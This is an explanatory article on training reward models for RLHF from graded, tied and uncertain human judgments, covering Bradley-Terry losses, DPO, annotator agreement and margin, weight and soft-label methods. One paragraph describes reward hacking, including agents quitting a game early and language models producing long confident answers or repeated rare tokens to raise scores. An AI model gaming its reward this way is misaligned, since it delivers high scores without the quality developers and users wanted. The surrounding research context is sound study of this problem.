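# Training reward models on graded, uncertain and incomplete human judgments

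## How human judgments become a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers train it on human judgments, then use its scores to train a second network, the language model that people talk to. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers adopted it because most people can recognise a helpful answer or an engaging story when they read one, but nobody can write down a formula for either.

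Most reward models learn from simple comparisons in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. People can also give more detailed judgments, such as calling one response much better or barely better, declaring a tie, giving a range, or saying that they don't know. Whether this detail helps depends on how training uses it.

### Collecting comparisons

Take the prompt "Why do we have leap years?" Response A explains that the Earth needs about 365.24 days to circle the Sun, so the calendar adds a day every four years but skips most century years. Response B explains in one sentence that a year is slightly longer than 365 days, so we add a day every four years. Sensible people could disagree about which is better, because A is more complete but B is shorter. Suppose 75% of them would choose A.

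In practice, language models write the responses and paid annotators choose between them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from Nvidia, contains over 40,000 comparisons of responses from 17 models. Each pair required three to five annotators. More than 6,400 people took part, and each had to justify every choice in a sentence or two.

Developers ask raters to compare responses because people find comparing easier than scoring. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that a rater may hesitate between 7.3 and 8.1 for a single response and still know quite well which of two responses is more accurate.

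### From choices to scores

To get from choices to scores, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden quality score and that people's choices reflect the difference between two scores, with some noise. Write Δ for the reward gap, the score of A minus the score of B. Then

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

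A gap of 0 gives 50%. A gap of 1.1, as in the leap-year pair, gives 75%, because e^(−1.1) is about 0.333 and 1/1.333 is about 0.75. A gap of 3 gives 95%.

The network itself usually starts life as a language model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the common design: a small linear layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into one number. Training then adjusts the network's weights over thousands of pairs to lower the loss

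L = −log σ(Δ),

where Δ now runs from the response that the annotator chose to the one that the annotator rejected. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.29 when the chosen response leads by 1.1, and 1.39 when it trails by 1.1. Statisticians would recognise this as logistic regression on score differences. The recipe has barely changed: *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) sets it out in the same form.

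The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to the scores of both leap-year responses leaves the predicted preference at 75%, so comparisons alone don't set a zero point for the scores, and a response that scores 7 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response that scores 4 on another.

The Bradley-Terry model also makes assumptions about people that are not quite true. It gives each response one score, which implies that nobody should prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people do have such preferences when different qualities decide different comparisons. Annotators also differ in their tastes. A 75% preference for A could mean that everyone leans mildly towards A, or that three quarters of people firmly want the full explanation and one quarter firmly want the short one. The formula treats both cases alike.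 According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, pairwise choices cannot in general reveal such a mixture of tastes, and rankings of three or more responses are needed.

### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the language model unless the developer then fine-tunes it on the selected responses. Meta fine-tuned its Llama 3 models this way, typically with 10 to 30 responses per prompt, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would not change which response is selected.

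Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. The language model writes a response, and an algorithm raises the probability of responses that score well and lowers that of responses that score badly. A penalty of strength β keeps the model near its starting point. Lambert derives the exact optimum of this trade-off, in which each response's starting probability is multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is its score, and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The odds of writing A instead of B therefore grow by a factor of e^(Δ/β), where Δ is A's score minus B's. With β = 1, a gap of 1.1 triples the odds, and a gap of 5 multiplies them by almost 150. So if a reward model exaggerates the gap on a pair that divides people, the language model almost stops writing a response that a quarter of them wanted.

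Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. If the best language model is a known function of the reward, then the reward is also a function of the language model: it equals β·log(π/π₀), where π is the probability that the trained model gives a response and π₀ the probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The developer can therefore replace Δ in the loss above with

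β·log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β·log(π(B)/π₀(B))

and train the language model on the comparisons directly. DPO still rests on the Bradley-Terry model, and it inherits that model's treatment of binary answers.

All of these methods optimize against a reward model, which is an imperfect stand-in for human opinion. Reward hacking means gaining a high score from the reward model without the quality that the score was meant to measure. The term is older than chatbots, and Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mention agents that left a game early to avoid losing points. For language models, Lambert gives the examples of long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and of rare tokens that a model repeats because they raise the score. To measure the effect without paying for large numbers of human judgments, *Scaling Laws for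 Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of the annotators, trained other reward models on its labels, and optimized responses against those models. With both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the gold score rose to a maximum and then fell as optimization continued.

### Why a single binary answer has no finite best gap

Suppose one annotator judges the leap-year pair once and picks A. The slope of the loss −log σ(Δ) is −(1 − σ(Δ)), which is negative at every finite gap. Widening the gap therefore always lowers the loss, from 0.29 at a gap of 1.1 to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, and the loss never reaches a minimum. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) traces the problem to the loss's hidden assumption that the target probability is 1 for every pair, however narrow the preference. In DPO, the implied gap also grows without limit,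 and *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) shows that this happens for any value of β.

Now let many people judge the same pair, and let 75% choose A. The average loss becomes

L(Δ) = −0.75·log σ(Δ) − 0.25·log σ(−Δ).

The slope of the loss is σ(Δ) − 0.75, which is zero when σ(Δ) = 0.75, or Δ = log(0.75/0.25) = log 3 ≈ 1.10. Widening the gap beyond that now raises the loss, from 0.56 at log 3 to 1.26 at a gap of 5, because the judgments of people who chose B add a penalty for overconfidence.

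Disagreement between people shows how large the gap between two responses is. If everyone always picked A, the data would show that A is better but not by how much. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proved that, for agents that act over several steps, even infinitely many noise-free preferences may fail to identify the reward function under the usual preference model.

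In practice, a reward model's scores do not grow without limit, for two reasons. The network uses the same weights to score every pair, so similar pairs on which people chose differently work somewhat like repeated judgments of one pair. Developers also commonly stop after a single pass over the data, which Lambert describes as a guard against overfitting. But the size of any particular score gap then depends on which pairs the network happens to treat as similar and on when training stopped. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) proposes a more deliberate method, which moves each binary label during training part of the way towards the probability that the reward model currently predicts, so that rarely seen pairs have very little effect on the scores.

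A reward model is well calibrated if the probabilities it implies match how often people agree with it. To check this, one takes all the pairs with a gap near 1.1 and counts how often people chose the higher-scoring response, which should be about 75% of the time. One binary label per pair is enough, because the count pools many pairs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, compared reward models with the curve 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) in this way. Models trained only on judgments of helpfulness followed the curve closely. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments were slightly under-confident, meaning that people agreed with them more often than the gaps implied. If a model is poorly calibrated, one can correct its probabilities afterwards. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) did so by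 sorting pairs into bins by predicted probability and replacing the predictions in each bin with the observed share of people's choices. Calibration is measured on averages, so a reward model can be well calibrated overall and still be far off on the leap-year pair.

### The answers an annotator could give

A person who thinks A is slightly better than B could express this in several ways, and another person might judge the pair differently. Each row below gives one possible answer for the leap-year pair.

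| Format | Example answer | What it adds to a binary choice | What it leaves vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | "A is better." | (the baseline) | How much better, and how sure the annotator is |
| Rating | "A gets 4 out of 5, B gets 3." | A level for each response, so that two good answers look different from two bad ones | Whether two people mean the same by a 4; which response wins when the ratings are equal |
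| Graded preference | "A is slightly better." | An ordered strength | How large "slightly" is, and whether the steps are equal |
| Tie | "They are about equally good." | Evidence that the gap is small | How small, and how closely the annotator looked |
| Abstention | "I'm unsure." | A way to avoid a forced guess | The reason: too little knowledge, too close a call, or two unusable responses |
| Interval | "Between 60% and 85% of people would prefer A." | The annotator's own uncertainty about a value | Where in the range the value lies, and how firm the ends are |
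| Partial label | "A is slightly better or it's a tie; B is not better." | Some answers ruled out | Which of the remaining answers is right |
| Stated amount | "I would pay 20 cents to get A instead of B." | A size in a unit, so that 20 is twice 10 | Whether 20 cents means as much to the next person, and how cents convert into Δ |

Subtracting one response's rating from another's gives only a rough measure of which response people prefer and by how much. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both ratings and graded preferences for the same responses. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated strongly with the graded preferences (0.90), but when two responses had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to distinguish many pairs that people can tell apart side by side.

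A different weakness of graded scales is that their words have no defined numerical values. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. For the leap-year pair, one answer would then be enough to recover the gap of log 3, provided that annotators can estimate other people's preferences.

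Ties and abstentions are easy to confuse, and some scales merge them. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the lowest of the four levels in the data Meta collected for those models was "negligibly better / unsure". The general scheme in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) likewise has a middle level for pairs that the annotator finds about equal or cannot decide. But a tie is evidence that two responses are close in quality, whereas an annotator who doesn't know whether century years are leap years may be unsure about a pair in which one response is much better.

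### What datasets collect and what training keeps

Large preference datasets mostly contain graded preferences. The published labels in HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference have seven levels, from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). Annotators could choose any level except 0, or answer "neither response is valid". The compilers averaged the three most similar answers and rounded the result, which could produce a 0. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to discourage noncommittal answers.

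Much of this detail has never reached the reward model. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale but, as Lambert notes, reduced it to a binary signal for training. For Llama 3, Meta's annotators chose among four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". Meta kept only the pairs in the top two levels for training and treated those two levels alike. It also dropped the term in Llama 2's loss that gave stronger preferences a larger margin, because the benefit shrank as the data grew. Liu and colleagues object that this wastes answers annotators spent time on.

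Meta's choice makes some sense, because a loss that treats every preference as certain does the least damage on pairs where the preference is clear. But the reward model then gets no direct training on close calls. HelpSteer2-Preference likewise excluded 22% of its samples from training as low-confidence because their scores averaged to 0 after rounding. One such pair was scored −1, −1 and +1, meaning that two of three annotators slightly preferred the first response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap that best fits a two-to-one split is log 2, about 0.69. Three votes are too few to establish an exact gap, but they suggest a small one, and excluding the pair discards that information.

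## How reliably people rate, grade and compare

The HelpSteer2-Preference pair with votes of −1, −1 and +1 could have split for several reasons. The third annotator may have different tastes from the other two. All three may have found the responses so close that any of them might answer differently next week. Or the question may have produced the split, and the same people would have given both responses a 4 if they had been asked for ratings. Measuring reliability therefore means measuring agreement between people, each person's consistency over time, and consistency between formats. Problems with each call for different remedies. For example, hiring more annotators helps to measure a difference in taste but doesn't fix a badly chosen question.

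### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two people give the same answer. It falls automatically as the number of options grows. Two people who answer at random agree half the time with two options, 20% of the time with five and 14% with seven. Thoughtful annotators also agree less often when they have more options. If one thinks leap-year response A is "slightly better" and another thinks it is "better", the same opinions count as agreement on a binary form and disagreement on a graded one. In *PersistBench* (2026), exact agreement among three AI judges fell from 40% on a five-point scale to 13% on a ten-point scale, although the variance of their scores, adjusted for the length of the scale, rose only from 0.073 to 0.088.

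Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each person kept the same mix of answers but assigned them to items at random. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. Chance alone would give about 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.714 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.43.

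Kappa can be 0 even when annotators almost always agree. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of test items and another accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0 because an annotator who accepts everything provides no evidence about the one pair the other did not accept.

Plain kappa also treats a near miss and a complete reversal alike. Weighted kappa doesn't:

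κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij·o_ij) / (Σ w_ij·e_ij),

where o_ij is the share of items to which one person gave answer i and the other answer j, e_ij is the share expected by luck, and w_ij is a penalty, often (i − j)². On a scale from −3 to +3, an answer of +1 against +2 costs 1, and −3 against +3 costs 36. This suits graded preferences, provided that the steps are about equal in size.

Rank correlation compares only the order in which two people rank items. It is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. If one person rates three responses 1, 2 and 3 and another rates them 3, 4 and 5, their rank correlation is perfect although they never give the same response the same score.

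### Agreement between people

Agreement depends heavily on the subject. Among the research reports, kappa ranged from 0.50 for law and regulation to 0.35 for the arts. A reward model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, so the overall agreement of 71.4% isn't quite the practical ceiling that *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* takes it to be for any model trained on the labels. If 75% of people prefer the same response in every pair, two people agree 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, while a model that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a random person 75% of the time.

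Disagreements on individual pairs can also cancel out in aggregate. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares crowdworkers with screened experts on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts. The groups disagreed substantially on individual pairs but ranked the six models that wrote the responses in the same order. The matching rankings are reassuring for a leaderboard, which averages over thousands of pairs, but less so for a reward model, which has to score individual responses.

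### Asking the same person twice

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of these people rejudged a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first said "much better" and 58.6% when they had said "slightly better". Switching to "about the same" counted as inconsistent, so random guessing would have produced a rate below 50%.

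The two groups contain only 46 and 29 comparisons, so the difference between them could be luck, though it is in the expected direction. If a person picks a given response with probability p each time, the chance of making the same choice twice is p² + (1 − p)². Ignoring ties, rates of 58.6% and 73.9% correspond to p of about 71% and 85%, or reward gaps of 0.9 and 1.7. Even for "much better" pairs, then, a person would pick the preferred response only about 85% of the time, while the binary loss assumes certainty. The researchers kept only the "much better" pairs for their reward model, much as Meta did for Llama 3.

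People seem to answer more consistently when the question is narrower. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked annotators how similar two responses were, then repeated some pairs in reverse order after a substantial delay. It reports that each annotator's answers were highly stable. A change in an annotator's priorities has less effect on judgments of similarity than on preferences.

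### Ratings against choices

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether people's ratings imply the same preferences as their direct choices. Annotators rated responses from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, on a scale of 1 to 7. Separately, they chose the better of two responses or called them equal. The researchers treated the higher-rated response in each pair as the one the ratings preferred. They repeated the exercise with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, as the judge.

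| Outcome | People (500 comparisons) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (about 42,000 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Tie in ratings, winner in choices | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Winner in ratings, tie in choices | 17.5% | 19.4% |

Ratings and choices therefore disagreed on 59.4% of comparisons for people and 58% for GPT-3.5-Turbo (the paper's introduction swaps these totals). About three quarters of the human mismatches involve a tie in only one format. But when neither format produced a tie, people's ratings and choices still favored opposite options about a third of the time, compared with half for coin flips.

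The format may not explain all of this disagreement, because people who use the same format disagree too. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the majority of three others, giving full credit for a match and half credit when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%. The same scoring applied to the human column above gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%. By this measure, switching format produced no more disagreement than switching people, so the 59.4% includes ordinary noise as well as any effect of format. GPT-3.5-Turbo's ties are hard to interpret because the researchers recorded "equal" whenever its choice changed with the order of the responses.

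Whether people rate or compare responses probably has some effect of its own. In one example, annotators who compared two responses favoured the denser one and found the other dull, whereas those who rated them marked the denser one down for being dense and for straying from the instructions. Mismatches between ratings and comparisons were also more common when the responses were close in quality.

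The researchers then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses to 553 new prompts. Human judges compared the selected responses with those of an older OpenAI model. When the judges chose between responses directly, the choice-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When the judges gave ratings, the choice-trained model's gain was 4.3 points and the rating-trained model's was 5. Bansal and colleagues conclude that evaluation favours the model trained on the same format. Only the direct choices clearly support this, because the choice-trained model led by 5.9 points there, while the rating-trained model led by just 0.7 under ratings. Ratings may have failed to detect a real advantage, since they produced more ties in the earlier test.

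### Experts judging paintings

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the format, because the same experts judged the same images both ways. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, rated 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and coloration. After two days' rest, they compared 612 pairs per genre on the same qualities, with ties allowed. The researchers then turned each expert's answers into rankings. Those based on comparisons ordered two paintings the same way as the group's consensus 78.7% of the time, and those based on ratings did so 69.4% of the time.

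Each expert made many more comparisons than ratings, which by itself makes a ranking steadier. A fairer test converts each expert's ratings into verdicts on the same 612 pairs. All five experts agreed on 28.7% of pairs after this conversion, and on 42.4% when they compared the paintings directly. Without the conversion, the gap looks much larger, because all five gave the same score to only 5.7% of paintings. Most of that larger gap comes from counting scores with five options on single paintings instead of verdicts with three options on pairs. The experts always rated the paintings before comparing them, so familiarity may explain some of the higher agreement in comparisons.

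The experts used the rating scale differently, even though a side panel showed reference paintings for the score levels. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of ratings, another in 81%. If different people rate different responses, a reward model trained on the raw scores partly learns who did the rating. Subtracting each person's average from their scores and dividing by the spread of those scores removes much of the difference between raters, as long as everyone rated items of similar quality.

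When comparing pairs, some experts never declared a tie, while others did so in up to 25.7% of comparisons. Experts who declared more ties tended to agree less with the consensus. When Zhao and colleagues included repeated pairs, individual experts gave the same answer 78% to 93% of the time. As few as ten other pairs separated the repeats, so remembering earlier answers may have made the experts more consistent.

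The comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time and the ratings about 7. A single comparison was not especially slow, but each genre had 612 pairs to compare and only 50 paintings to rate. One expert's comparisons gave a ranking that correlated 0.86 with the full panel's. Ratings from three experts correlated 0.91 with their own panel's ranking and took about 1.4 hours in total, compared with 7.2 for the one expert's comparisons. The three are part of the panel they are checked against, which inflates the correlation, but when expert time is limited, it may be better to rank a fixed set by adding raters than by collecting more comparisons. Reward modelling usually involves separate prompts with two responses each, so one comparison replaces two ratings and the time saved by rating mostly disappears.

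### How many points a scale should have

*What Is Missing* (2026) cites older survey research which found that people repeat their own answers less reliably on scales with more than ten categories, and that the benefits of adding categories level off at seven. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) reviews more of this literature and calls it inconclusive on whether more points are better. It also describes an experiment in which numbering a seven-point scale from −3 to +3 instead of 1 to 7 shifted answers towards the positive end. On the HelpSteer comparison scale, a similar shift would favour the second response.

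*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of how the grading scale affects the reliability of human scores. Twelve graduate students scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. Unlike rank correlation, it drops if one person always scores two points lower than another. It was 0.957 on the 0–5 scale, 0.941 on the 0–10 scale and 0.953 on the 0–100 scale.

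These figures describe the average of twelve people, and few preference datasets have twelve annotators per pair. If R is the reliability of a twelve-person average, the reliability of one person is R/(12 − 11R), which gives about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63. A single person's score is therefore much noisier than the average, and the choice of scale makes a modest difference. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, such as 3.5 out of 5, so their study compares ranges of numbers and does not settle whether five options are better than seven.

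### Estimating how reliable each annotator is

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests that there is no natural cutoff for removing careless annotators. It measured how much each person's answers varied within a theme, relative to random answering, and found a continuous spread with no separate cluster of bad annotators. Developers could instead keep everyone and give their answers different weights.

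Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, do this with a confusion matrix for each annotator. They assume that every pair has a hidden true verdict t: A is better, a tie, or B is better. The entry C_tk is the probability that the annotator answers k when the truth is t. Nobody knows the truth or the matrices at the start, so the researchers estimate both by expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps:

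1. Given the current matrices, compute the probability of each verdict for every pair. It is proportional to π_t, the overall frequency of verdict t, times the product of C_tk over the answers that the pair received.
2. Given those probabilities, re-estimate each annotator's matrix as the share of each answer k among pairs with truth t, counting every pair in proportion to its probability of being t. Update π_t to the average probability of t.

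Suppose two erratic annotators choose A and a dependable one chooses B. Let π be 0.4 for A, 0.2 for a tie and 0.4 for B. The erratic annotators each answer A with probability 0.5 when the true verdict is A, 0.4 when it is a tie and 0.3 when it is B. The dependable one answers B with probability 0.05, 0.15 and 0.85 in the same three cases. The product is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.85 ≈ 0.031 for B and about 0.005 each for A and a tie. B therefore has a probability of about 76%, even though two of the three annotators chose A.

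On MultiPref, this procedure raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%. Huang and colleagues dropped the ties and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. With DPO on a Llama 3 model, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult prompts, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. For a Qwen model it fell from 78.2% to 77.1%, though other measures improved. The method also did well on HelpSteer2. That dataset doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers used each answer's position in the list as a stand-in, which makes it hard to attribute the gains to knowledge of individual annotators.

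The method's weak point is that it assumes one true verdict, so someone who consistently prefers short explanations will look unreliable if most annotators prefer long ones. The reliability score averages the diagonal of the matrix, so the way someone uses ties can also lower it. An annotator who always identifies the better response but never says "tie" scores 1, 0 and 1 on the three verdicts, for an average of 0.67. The mean on MultiPref was 0.646, so a middling score need not indicate carelessness.

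*How Humans Help LLMs* has a simpler model that allows for differences in taste. With probability η the annotator considers a pair carefully and chooses A as often as the population does, with probability p. Otherwise the annotator flips a coin. The chance of choosing A is then

ηp + (1 − η)/2.

If p = 0.75 and η = 0.8, raters choose A 70% of the time, and the fitted reward gap shrinks from 1.10 to 0.85.

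A company can estimate η by having an expert label some of the same pairs, but close calls make this inefficient. On the leap-year pair, a fully careful annotator would agree with a careful expert 62.5% of the time, and one with η = 0.8 would agree 60% of the time. Even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator on three of the four datasets the researchers examined. A company that can afford that much expert time could have the experts do the labelling instead.

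The proposed alternative is to show annotators some pairs twice. The chance that the two answers match is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ is the probability that a careful annotator ends up guessing anyway. With δ = 0.1, full care gives 95% and η = 0.8 gives 86%, which is much easier to tell apart. The catch is that δ has to be the same for every pair. If people are less consistent on slight preferences, as the three-day repeat test tentatively suggests, an annotator who happens to get hard pairs will look careless. Someone who always picks the longer response, meanwhile, will pass without reading either.

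In the same model, a bonus for passing a consistency threshold motivates people mainly when they are near the threshold, while pay that rises linearly with measured consistency motivates them at every level. *How Humans Help LLMs* proves that, with n checked pairs, the company's loss from not observing quality directly shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and 1/n under linear pay. Going from 100 to 400 checks cuts the loss by a little over half with a bonus and by three quarters with linear pay. The results assume idealised annotators who weigh money against effort, and real ones may respond differently.

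### Which format suits which task

Comparisons have the clearest advantage when the standard is vague. In the painting study, they improved agreement most for overall quality and artistic conception, and least for coloration.

When quality depends on identifiable mistakes, it helps to have annotators mark them. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) had the same professional translators judge each translation in three ways. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that handles more than two annotators.

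| Task | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark errors in one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Choose the better of two, without marking errors | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Mark errors in two translations side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |

Showing translators two translations side by side barely helped unless they also marked errors. The formats gave the same result for which of two translations was better, or whether they tied, only 55% to 64% of the time, but almost always gave the same result for which translation system was better overall. Asking translators only to choose between translations can therefore still be sensible for ranking systems, since the researchers estimate that it costs about a third less than having them mark errors in single translations.

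Translations scored one at a time tied in about 7% of pairs, while direct choices tied in 16% to 19%, the opposite of the pattern Bansal and colleagues found. How often ratings tie depends more on the scale than on the responses. Error-based scores can take many values and seldom coincide, whereas two decent chat responses will often both get a 5 or 6 out of 7.

Developers still need ratings to know whether a response is good enough, since a bad response can win a comparison with another bad one. For ordinary chat responses, the case for comparisons is weaker than their popularity suggests. Comparisons are quick to collect and avoid differences in how people use numbers, but the human evidence from Bansal and colleagues covers 500 comparisons of a weak model's output and doesn't show whether ratings or comparisons are closer to what people want.

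Less is known about whether graded preferences reliably capture how strongly people prefer one response. The repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* counted an answer as consistent even if the person went from "much better" to "slightly better", so its 68% consistency rate measures only the direction of the preference.

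## Margins, weights and soft labels for graded preferences

The plain loss −log σ(Δ) treats "slightly better" the same as "much better". To use a graded preference, a developer has to turn the grade into a number and include it in the loss. The developer can subtract it from the reward gap Δ (a margin), multiply the loss by it (a weight), or use it as the target probability in place of 1 (a soft label). The developer picks the numbers by hand in all three cases, and the same human judgments can lead to very different reward gaps.

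### Margins

Meta introduced the margin loss in 2023 with its Llama 2 models:

L = −log σ(Δ − m).

Δ is again the preferred response's lead, and the margin m depends on the grade. Meta tried margins of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better / unsure". It also tried smaller margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

A margin makes training push harder to widen the gap on a pair. At a gap of 1.1, the slope of the plain loss is −0.25, and a margin of 3 steepens it to −0.87. The loss is still 0.69 when the gap equals the margin m, and it keeps falling as the gap widens, so the margin isn't a target. As with the plain loss, a single answer has no finite best gap.

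Now suppose that 75% of annotators prefer leap-year response A, 25% prefer B, and everyone says "slightly better", for a margin of 1 on every answer. The average loss is

L(Δ) = −0.75·log σ(Δ − 1) − 0.25·log σ(−Δ − 1).

The loss with the margin is lowest when e^Δ = e + √(e² + 3) ≈ 5.94, a gap of about 1.78, compared with 1.10 for the plain loss. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 1.78 means that 86% of people prefer A, so the reward model is overconfident if its gaps are read that way. A margin of 3 on every answer gives a gap of 3.70, or 98%. An even split still gives a gap of 0, so a constant margin widens the other gaps without reversing any of them.

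Because annotators had to choose either A or B, σ(Δ − 1) and σ(−Δ − 1) can't be read as the probabilities of choosing A and B. At a gap of 1.78 they are about 69% and 6%, which leaves about a quarter of the answers unaccounted for. That remainder would make sense if annotators could declare a tie.

Meta measured how often reward models with and without margins gave the higher score to the response that annotators preferred, on held-out helpfulness comparisons:

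| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gain from margins is about half a point overall and comes mostly from pairs that were already easy. Margins also pushed the scores towards two extreme clusters, and the larger set of margins did so more strongly. Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift. Meta therefore lost little by dropping the margin for Llama 3.

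### Weights

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues moved the number outside the logarithm:

L = −w·log σ(Δ),

with w = 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This is the same as putting a "much better" pair into the training data three times.

If everyone who judges a pair gives the same grade, the weight multiplies the whole average loss, so the best gap stays the same (1.10 in the 75% case). But the weight does change how much the pair influences the rest of the training. A network can't fit every pair at once, and when two pairs pull its parameters in different directions, the one with the larger weight tends to have more effect. Wang and colleagues expect this to help with labelling errors, because people make more of them on close calls, which get the smallest weight.

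Weights change the reward gap when the two camps differ in how strong their preferences are. Suppose 75% of people say that A is slightly better and the other 25% say that B is much better. If "slightly better" has a weight of 1 and "much better" has a weight of 3, the weighted votes are 0.75 × 1 for A and 0.25 × 3 for B. These are equal, so the best gap is 0. This result makes sense only if one person's "much better" is worth three times as much as another person's "slightly better".

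Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 6,766 pairs with each loss and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the reward model has to score the better of two responses higher. The weighted loss reached 92.7, and the plain and margin losses both reached 91.5. When training started from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings, the weighted loss reached 93.7, the margin loss 93.0 and the plain loss 92.7.

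A gap of about one point is weak evidence. The researchers used RewardBench itself to choose which saved version of each model to report. In the runs that started from scratch, the plain loss was the best of the three on reasoning tasks (97.9 against 96.0 for weights). Language models trained with DPO versions of the three losses scored 52.8 (plain), 52.6 (margin) and 52.9 (weights) on Arena-Hard, with error margins of nearly 3 points either way.

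Wang and colleagues also argue against margins. If annotators call a response much better and the model scores it higher by 1, the margin loss is 2.13, while the weighted loss is 0.94. They worry that such a high loss on a correct prediction could lead the model away from it. But the gradient from that pair still pushes the model to widen the gap, so any harm would have to come through other pairs, whose scores change as the network is updated to widen this one.

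### Soft labels

A soft label replaces the target of 1 with a probability p:

L = −p·log σ(Δ) − (1 − p)·log σ(−Δ).

This has the same form as the average loss over a divided crowd, and its minimum is at Δ = log(p/(1 − p)), so even a single answer now gives a finite gap. Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values for four grades, which cap the gap at 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62.

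Apple used soft labels for the models described in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024). Its annotators chose among four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better", and also graded each response on its own for qualities such as truthfulness and conciseness. Apple used these single-response grades as an extra term in training, and reports that the soft-label loss worked better than Llama 2's margin loss. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports that the next generation of models kept both a preference loss and single-response grades.

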